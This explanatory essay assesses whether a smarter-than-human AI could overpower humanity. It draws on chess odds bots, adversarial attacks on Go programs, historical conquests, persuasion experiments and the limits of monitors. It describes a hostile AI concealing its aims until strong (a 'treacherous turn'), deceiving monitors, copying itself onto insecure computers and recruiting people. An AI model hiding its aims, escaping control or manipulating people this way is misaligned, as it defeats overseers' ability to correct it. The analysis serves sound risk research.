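The blogger titotal tested Miles's comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14, a leading chess program, about 3549, so *D* is −2,449 and titotal's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^6.12), or about one in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten by avoiding obvious blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. The games were roughly even when Stockfish started without its two bishops. titotal took about 50 games to win once when a rook was missing, and never won when only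 a knight was missing.

Stockfish is not designed for such games. It chooses moves that hold up against the best reply, so it does not favor traps that a human would probably miss. Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to set such traps. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of games against networks that imitate human play, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a colleague explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

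In 2024 one of these adapted bots, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, did better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he drew four and lost six of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the other four. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best speed chess players, played three of the bots and was surprised to lose even when the engine started without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

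The slowest games are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The human players had 90 minutes each and played for prize money, while the engine moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won it. In the table, "blitz" means about three minutes a player plus a second or two per move, and "bullet" means about one minute.

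| Engine starts without | Human side | Pace | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Liang | Mostly blitz | 68% |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly blitz | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
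| Queen (human lacks a knight) | Xiong | Blitz | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | 50% |

The Elo formula also converts these scores into ratings. In Jerusalem the engine took 22 of 31 points from opponents with an average rating of 2166. Solving for *D* gives 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155, so the engine without its rook played like someone rated 2321, roughly FIDE Master standard. Against top-50 grandmasters at blitz speed, the same calculation gives 2909. The gap of nearly 600 points comes mostly from the extra time the humans in Jerusalem had to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. The world's best players are rated well above both figures, so they should win if they have enough time.

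Winning still takes nearly flawless play. In Jerusalem, everyone who won with an extra rook scored at least 97% for accuracy, and some players who scored 90% to 92% lost. Results from casual online games probably overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win move on to harder settings while those who lose keep trying, and that many people play too fast because the engine does.

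For decades, strong players assumed that an extra rook was enough to beat any opponent. They underestimated what a much more skilful player could do with less, and titotal's results with Stockfish would have led them to the same mistake. titotal has a blitz rating of only 1200 on Lichess. According to a survey that Kaufman cites in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player in spring 2025 needed a rating of about 2767 on the same scale to break even against the adapted engine when it played without its queen but moved first.

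But titotal's main conclusion still holds, because some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. How large they must be depends partly on the weaker player's skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder it away. Humanity's resources would likewise help only if people used them competently.

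### Conflict without fixed rules

In chess, both players see the whole board, know they are playing, and can rely on every piece to stay on their side. A real conflict involves secrets, new technology and allies who defect, and titotal accepts that all these favour the more intelligent side. The AI might also choose when the conflict begins. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a superintelligence would not reveal itself while weak, so people might never get to use their early advantage.

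Other differences favour people. If they caught a hostile AI early, their advantage could be much greater than an extra queen, since the AI might face the world's armies while depending on its enemies for electricity and servers. titotal observes that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its servers. People can also make many moves at once, call for help or switch off the opponent, none of which chess allows.

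Practice also matters. The adapted bots had played over a million games online by December 2025, and they could lose without consequence. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one try, with limited foresight, in a world it could not simulate exactly. The chess results therefore can't tell us how much military or economic power a given advantage in intelligence could overcome. They are good evidence only against the simple rules that the smarter side always wins and that a large material advantage is always safe.

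### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A program that is far better than people overall can also have a weakness that people can exploit, as happened in Go. MIRI's *The Problem* recounts that in about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, in more than 97% of games.

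Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

The attacker was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. So an amateur could beat the attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo would beat the amateur. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's trick by studying its games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with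 which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The improved program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation.
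- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat nearly every attacker it had already met. A newly trained one still won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence, although it rarely won when the program was allowed to search much further ahead.
- **A different kind of neural network.** This ruled out the old design as the cause, because the new program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

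The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack took few resources. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

These results count against the idea that a superintelligence would have no exploitable flaws. But the researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, and their copy of it never learned from a defeat. People might be able to practice against a hostile AI in this way if they held a copy of it, but not once they had lost control of it. Humans have blind spots too, and the chess bots learned to win by looking for them.

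### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Small groups have sometimes overcome far larger ones. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that gave Portugal strong control over trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that the invaders had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not by a huge margin. They also knew little about the places they invaded and often fought each other. He concludes that an AI with modest advantages might be able to do something similar.

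One objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, after its defenders had driven Cortés out and killed many of his men, and it killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, whose death led to a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's best reply is Albuquerque's conquests, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque had powerful naval guns, and he took ports and sea routes but not the large inland states behind them.

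The other main objection is that the invaders were not a small side. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Without the Tlaxcalans, he would almost certainly have lost. Kokotajlo regards winning such allies as part of the invaders' skill. An AI might also exploit quarrels between countries or companies, but it would then be relying on human cooperation, at least until it no longer needed its allies.

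These cases also leave out the expeditions that failed, which makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them survived. The Spaniards were also no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the comparison is about technology, experience and divided opponents. These conquests are strong evidence that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but weak evidence about how often that happens or what intelligence alone could do.

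### Other animals

Humans are much more intelligent than other animals. They are weaker than gorillas and slower than deer, yet they decide whether most large animals have anywhere to live. But humans became dominant slowly, and other animals could not work out what humans were planning or join forces against them. People would understand much more about a hostile AI than gorillas understand about people, especially since people would have built it.

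The software developer Maciej Cegłowski draws the opposite lesson from animals in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He says Albert Einstein's intelligence would not get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein would have to use force, and the cat might do well in the struggle. Cegłowski's other example is the "Emu War" of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up after killing a small fraction of them.

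Both examples are less reassuring over a longer period. Owners take unwilling cats to the vet every day, using food, towels and closed doors, and they decide where their cats live and whether they have kittens. In Australia, the government paid hunters a bounty instead of sending more soldiers, and hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. In both cases, people succeeded by changing their method. But Cegłowski is right that it is hard to make a particular individual do a particular thing. That difficulty matters most if an AI needs skilled work from people determined to refuse, and much less if it only needs to get past them.

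Sceptics point out that the cleverest people seldom run countries. But a president can direct thousands of clever people, so numbers and organisation may matter more than individual brilliance.

### Many copies instead of one genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He assumes only that they could do anything a person could do while working remotely, and argues that there could soon be enough of them to succeed if they all wanted to and worked together.

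His arithmetic relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy then runs on 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used in training could instead run the finished system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 320 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

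The result is very sensitive to the size of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At Karnofsky's running cost, that much computation would support only about 160,000 copies for a year. A developer is not limited to the computation it used for training, however. A gigawatt can power about 1.4 million H100 chips, ignoring cooling and other overheads, and each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If one copy needs 10¹⁴, a one-gigawatt data centre could run

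1.4 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 14 million copies

at once. If a copy needs 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, the number falls to 1.4 million. Chips in real use also fall well short of their top speed. Running 300 million copies at the lower cost would take at least 21 gigawatts, so Karnofsky's population would need an enormous amount of hardware, but not an impossible amount.

Karnofsky assumes AI copies that can do everything a remote worker can, which present systems cannot yet do. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them might be much less useful than a million people with different knowledge. But they would not sleep, and each could have the skills of a highly paid scientist or engineer. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only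 the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off computers would make an AI takeover harder, and says the AIs would need a "headquarters", somewhere they could run safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or appear to work normally for a company while using its machines for their own ends. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and build up enough strength that attacking them would bring heavy losses. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because one that escaped could copy itself onto the many computers doing other work.

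### AI on humanity's side

Karnofsky's numbers assume that the AIs all take the same side. If a tenth of 300 million copies became hostile and the rest stayed loyal, people would have 270 million AIs on their side against 30 million. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if AIs everywhere had goals different from humanity's and were willing to cooperate against humans.

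Whether AIs would join forces against humans depends on how similar they are. Copies of one model are identical, so a training flaw that made one hostile would probably affect them all. Models from rival companies differ more in their training, although the companies use similar methods and data. Even if several models turned out hostile, they would have to find each other and agree on a plan without alerting anyone, and trust each other to keep to it. It is therefore a mistake to assume that all AIs would act together, or that every AI that seems helpful would side with humans.

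Loyal AIs would not have to be as capable as the hostile one. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might defeat a much more intelligent rogue, because it would have humanity's resources behind it. Chess gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. If a fair opponent for an engine of about 3500 is rated 2400 when the engine lacks a rook, the rook is worth about 1,100 points. A loyal engine 500 points weaker than its rival but with an extra rook would then have a net advantage of 600 points, and an expected score of

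1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97.

The calculation assumes that the weaker engine is trying to win. If people relied on AI advisers that secretly favoured the other side, the advisers could waste the extra rook, and people might not understand the game well enough to notice.

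## Whether AI can persuade and deceive people well enough

An AI adviser that secretly worked for the other side would be dangerous only if people believed it and followed its advice. A hostile AI that needed human help would rely on some combination of changing people's opinions, getting them to act against their own interests, and hiding its aims for a long time. Most experiments measure changes of opinion, which can be tested in minutes without harming anyone.

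An AI's success at changing people's opinions doesn't show that it can get them to act or keep them deceived for years. Suppose a chatbot convinces a bank employee that her bank's security rules are too strict. She may still follow them because she could lose her job for breaking one. If she does break one, the chatbot has misled one person on one occasion. To conceal a plan for years, it would also have to mislead auditors, engineers and perhaps other AI systems as evidence accumulated.

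### Opinions and actions

The kind of persuasion that changes people's opinions can differ from the kind that gets them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign one, except in a control group, whose members talked with an AI about something non-political. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website.

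But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few cases, a moderate correlation could still exist. Even so, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight at winning signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could mix techniques.

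One likely reason is that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Signing a petition also involves almost no effort or risk, so we can't infer much from these results about whether AI could get people to harm themselves or betray an employer.

### Why chatbots persuade and what it costs in accuracy

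*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of how AI affects people's opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, measured as the difference between participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows what increased this effect.

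| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

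The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to pick the draft reply most likely to change a person's mind. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Size alone mattered less, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding 1.6 points. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power. Training methods may improve persuasion much faster, so this calculation does not set a limit for a superintelligence.

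Tailoring arguments to the individual added surprisingly little. The amount of information mattered more, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy fell as a result. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

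In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched members of the public with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary online workers. Among people who had opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

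The debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. The AI therefore won by saying more, not by arguing better word for word. It might have no such lead in spoken conversation, because people can't listen that fast.

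People were poor at noticing errors in these many claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders had conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The 2026 contest is stronger evidence because its human persuaders were more skilled and had more reason to try hard.

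### Persuasion over weeks and months

The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the expert contest again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. To change people's opinions lastingly, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them.

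Repeated AI persuasion had little effect in the best test of everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot built for the study. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. One open conversation on the subject moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the question, the hidden campaign would have changed the vote by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

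The chatbot had few natural openings for its hidden campaign. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never did so with 40% of users. Users whose conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their views no more. They also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained, and a more forceful campaign might have worked better, but at a greater risk of discovery.

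This is good evidence that a chatbot couldn't quietly change what a whole country thinks. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could sway a decision that managers ask it for advice on, because the AI wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

People can also become attached to an AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and compared them with 1,506 others who had only one conversation. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4. But people grew sadder about ending the conversations as the month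 went on, and their sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions.

People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the AI more than those who discussed politics, as measured by questions such as whether they acted on its advice. The gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. So people can rely more on a system even while they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether such users would follow harmful advice. They also found that a moderately warm version produced stronger attachment than the warmest one.

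### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction was that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this kind of persuasion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticise tests that measure only whether people believe a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity of their own accord, so a donation doesn't show that anyone could talk them into something dangerous.

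The objection applies to the most impressive result involving money so far. In the last of the expert contests, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

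*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that comes closer to a real conflict of interest. Its 1,242 participants were either quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, or persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. That answer was wrong about half the time. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human persuader promoted the wrong answer, and to 55% when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, reduced accuracy from 75% to 58% on a different set of questions.

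The quiz takers did learn to be wary. At first, they followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question, to about 4 points by the tenth. After someone remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, Claude's later attempts to persuade that person succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. An AI that repeatedly misleads people on questions they can judge for themselves therefore gradually loses their trust.

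People may not notice that advice is harmful when they cannot easily judge it. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would have chosen badly anyway, an increase of that size would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that the choices were financial and emotional, and that the advisers did not need to be told which tactics to use.

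Results also depend heavily on the topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking with the model. In the finance task, the model made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments. It had no clear effect on what people did with their money in the public policy and health tasks. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people about policy, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative technique such as an appeal to fear, compared with 9% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The instruction to manipulate did not make the model more successful, so counting such techniques is a poor way to measure the danger.

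In romance scams, criminals spend weeks building an emotional relationship by text message, then press the victim to invest in a fake scheme. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of whom had been trafficked. At one company they mapped, 87% of staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, nearly all of it in writing.

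The researchers then had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one of them an AI, while believing that both were human. Volunteers trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests. The sample was very small, and the requests did not involve ruinous investments. But the scams themselves show that text from a stranger can lead some people to give up their savings. Whether it would work on any particular person is less clear, because scammers contact huge numbers of people and drop those who seem unpromising.

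| Experiment | AI compared with | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Professional canvassers | Part of a £1 bonus | AI raised three times as much extra money |
| Liu and colleagues | Paid amateurs | Rewards for correct answers | Accuracy fell 15 points with AI and 8 with people |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Information cards | Part of a small bonus | Clear effect on money in finance only |
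| Gressel and colleagues | Human operators | Compliance with requests | 46% against 18% |

No experiment has combined trained persuaders, a real conflict of interest and high stakes, so nobody has refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. But the reasoning behind it looks much weaker. They thought human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible, yet AI has outperformed every group of trained persuaders that researchers have tested against it in writing. They could reply that their prediction was meant to allow for minor human weaknesses such as slow typing. Even then, the prediction would not be reassuring, because a hostile AI would have no reason to type slowly. On present evidence, the prediction is probably wrong for written conversations with small stakes, and it remains open for decisions that could end someone's career or life.

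### Why people may be hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the best general case for human resistance to persuasion and deception in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If people believed whatever they heard, he argues, others would have exploited them so badly that evolution would have favoured those who ignored everyone. Communication survived because listeners check what they hear against what they already know, judge the arguments, and remember who has been reliable and who has something to gain. When in doubt, they tend to reject a message, so Mercier thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

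He argues that propaganda mostly works when it repeats what its audience already thinks, and that many false beliefs have little influence on behaviour. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. Many people said they believed it, but only one went there with a gun to free them.

Evidence from political campaigns supports his view. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on contact with voters in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero, even though the results came from professional campaigns with large budgets. The hidden chatbot campaign had a similarly small effect, and the quiz takers who stopped trusting Claude behaved much as Mercier would expect.

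His argument is less reassuring about an AI that is usually right. People who judge a source by its record would have good reason to trust a system that had given them excellent advice for years, and that trust would make a rare piece of bad advice more dangerous. Checking a claim against existing knowledge also fails when the listener knows little about the subject. A manager who approves a technical change because the AI recommends it may be acting sensibly.

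Hearing opposing arguments also helps protect people. In the expert contest, the AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points and the debaters by 8.3. If opposing efforts cancelled out, an AI arguing against a debater would gain only 4.6 points, and one arguing against an equally persuasive AI would gain nothing. Real arguments may not cancel out exactly, but public debate makes it harder for one side to dominate. Someone who receives a private request may lack this protection because they may hear only one side.

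Warnings can help too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI models can sound confident while presenting one-sided information and may have been instructed to persuade. One version of the warning also said which way the AI would argue, which is possible only if somebody already knows what the AI is trying to achieve.

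### Spotting lies and protecting key people

People are bad at recognising a lie from the way someone tells it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined studies in which more than 24,000 participants judged, without special equipment or training, whether speakers were lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to assume that people were honest.

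Most of these judgements were about strangers, and the participants had no way to check the facts. In ordinary life, people usually discover lies later, through documents, witnesses or contradictions. The 54% figure therefore shows that intuition is a poor defence, but it doesn't show that lies usually succeed in the end. Organisations that require evidence for important requests are much safer than those that rely on someone's intuition.

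Average resistance matters less if an AI needs only a few people. To win an election it would have to influence millions of voters, but a single administrator may control access to an important computer system. Suppose an AI approaches such people one at a time. Each has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, a 10% chance of reporting the approach and an 85% chance of doing neither. If the AI can keep trying until one of the first two things happens, the probability that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

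0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33.

That is far higher than the 5% chance of success with any one person. Doubling the reporting rate to 20% would reduce the AI's overall chance of success to one in five, and so would halving the chance that each person agrees. The calculation assumes that a single report would stop the AI, which is true only if someone takes the report seriously. Rules that require two people to approve an important action also help, since the AI must then mislead both.

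### Hiding aims until it is strong enough

All these defences work better when people already suspect something. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a capable AI with hostile aims might give them no reason to. While it was weak, people would switch it off or retrain it if it were openly hostile, so it would cooperate. Its behaviour might even improve as it grew more intelligent, until it was too strong for people to stop. Bostrom calls its sudden turn to open hostility at that point a "treacherous turn".

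Good behaviour would then tell people little about the AI's aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is hostile, and that a harmless system always passes its safety tests. If a hostile one passes only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the system is hostile to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

But if a hostile system is clever enough to pass every time, the chance is still 10% after the test. Bostrom adds that a long record of improving safety could make matters worse, because people would conclude that more intelligent systems are safer and give them more freedom.

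The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2015 that an AI with bad values would probably reveal them before it learned to hide them well. Deceiving experts for years is difficult, and early systems would presumably be bad at it. Developers would catch these systems, learn what to look for and become harder to fool.

This reply has some support, because testers have already caught AI models deceiving them. But it holds only if later systems resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and if developers have time to apply those lessons. Rapid progress would shorten that time. Developers must also correct the underlying aim, not just the behaviour that revealed it. This may be hard to confirm, because a system that has stopped deceiving people could look the same from outside as one that has become better at it.

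Deception is hard to keep up for long if it creates many chances of exposure. If an AI has 1,000 chances a year to give itself away, and the risk each time is 0.1%, its chance of staying hidden for the year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A widely used model has far more conversations than that, so even a tiny risk per conversation would soon expose it. However, an AI that did its job well would seldom need to lie, and people might dismiss a slip as an ordinary error.

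Some people have kept up a deception for years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, even though he worked among people whose job was to catch spies. Nobody knows how typical he was, because nobody can count the spies who were never caught. Researchers can also examine an AI's internal activity directly, a kind of inspection that Hanssen did not face.

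Anthropic has a team that studies how AI models work inside. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team considered tools for reading a model's internal activity helpful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Tools that check only a model's messages can miss deception, since deceptive messages can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, and the filters detected none of them. Most of the messages were friendly and harmless when taken one at a time.

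Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones. Investigators would have to check about 10,000 alarms, of which fewer than 1% would be genuine. But if every copy of the model has the same hidden aim, confirming a single case could be enough to justify withdrawing them all.

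## What AI systems can do through computers, money and hired people

An AI that kept its aims hidden would still need a way to act in the physical world, and the usual answer is that it could get people to act for it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a hostile AI that began with only an internet connection could hide copies of itself on insecure computers, steal money from bank accounts, and use payment, blackmail or propaganda to get people to work for it. By then, Ord thinks, it would be as powerful as a rich criminal underworld and harder to get rid of. He argues that it would not need robots, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by getting millions of others to fight for them rather than by personal strength.

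Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, make a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. They also note that people sometimes act for an AI without being asked, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and many of them demanded it back.

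These comparisons show that a body is not essential, but they leave out how hard it would be for an AI to get people's help. An imprisoned crime boss already has an organisation outside and people who fear him, whereas an AI would have to build an organisation. Complaining about a lost chatbot also takes little effort or risk. Whether the argument works depends on how an AI would get computers, money and helpers, and on what could stop it at each step.

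### Somewhere to run

Karnofsky suggests that a hostile AI could stay on its developer's computers and appear to work normally. It would not have to pay for computers, but the developer could inspect it or switch it off at any time. To avoid this, it would have to copy itself elsewhere, and large models need unusual machines. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least nine chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each.

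A home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about one fortieth of the model. Thousands of home computers could together hold all of it, but their internet connections are far slower than the links between chips in a server, so the model would run very slowly. Ordinary machines could therefore store Ord's hidden copies, but a large model would need a data centre to do much.

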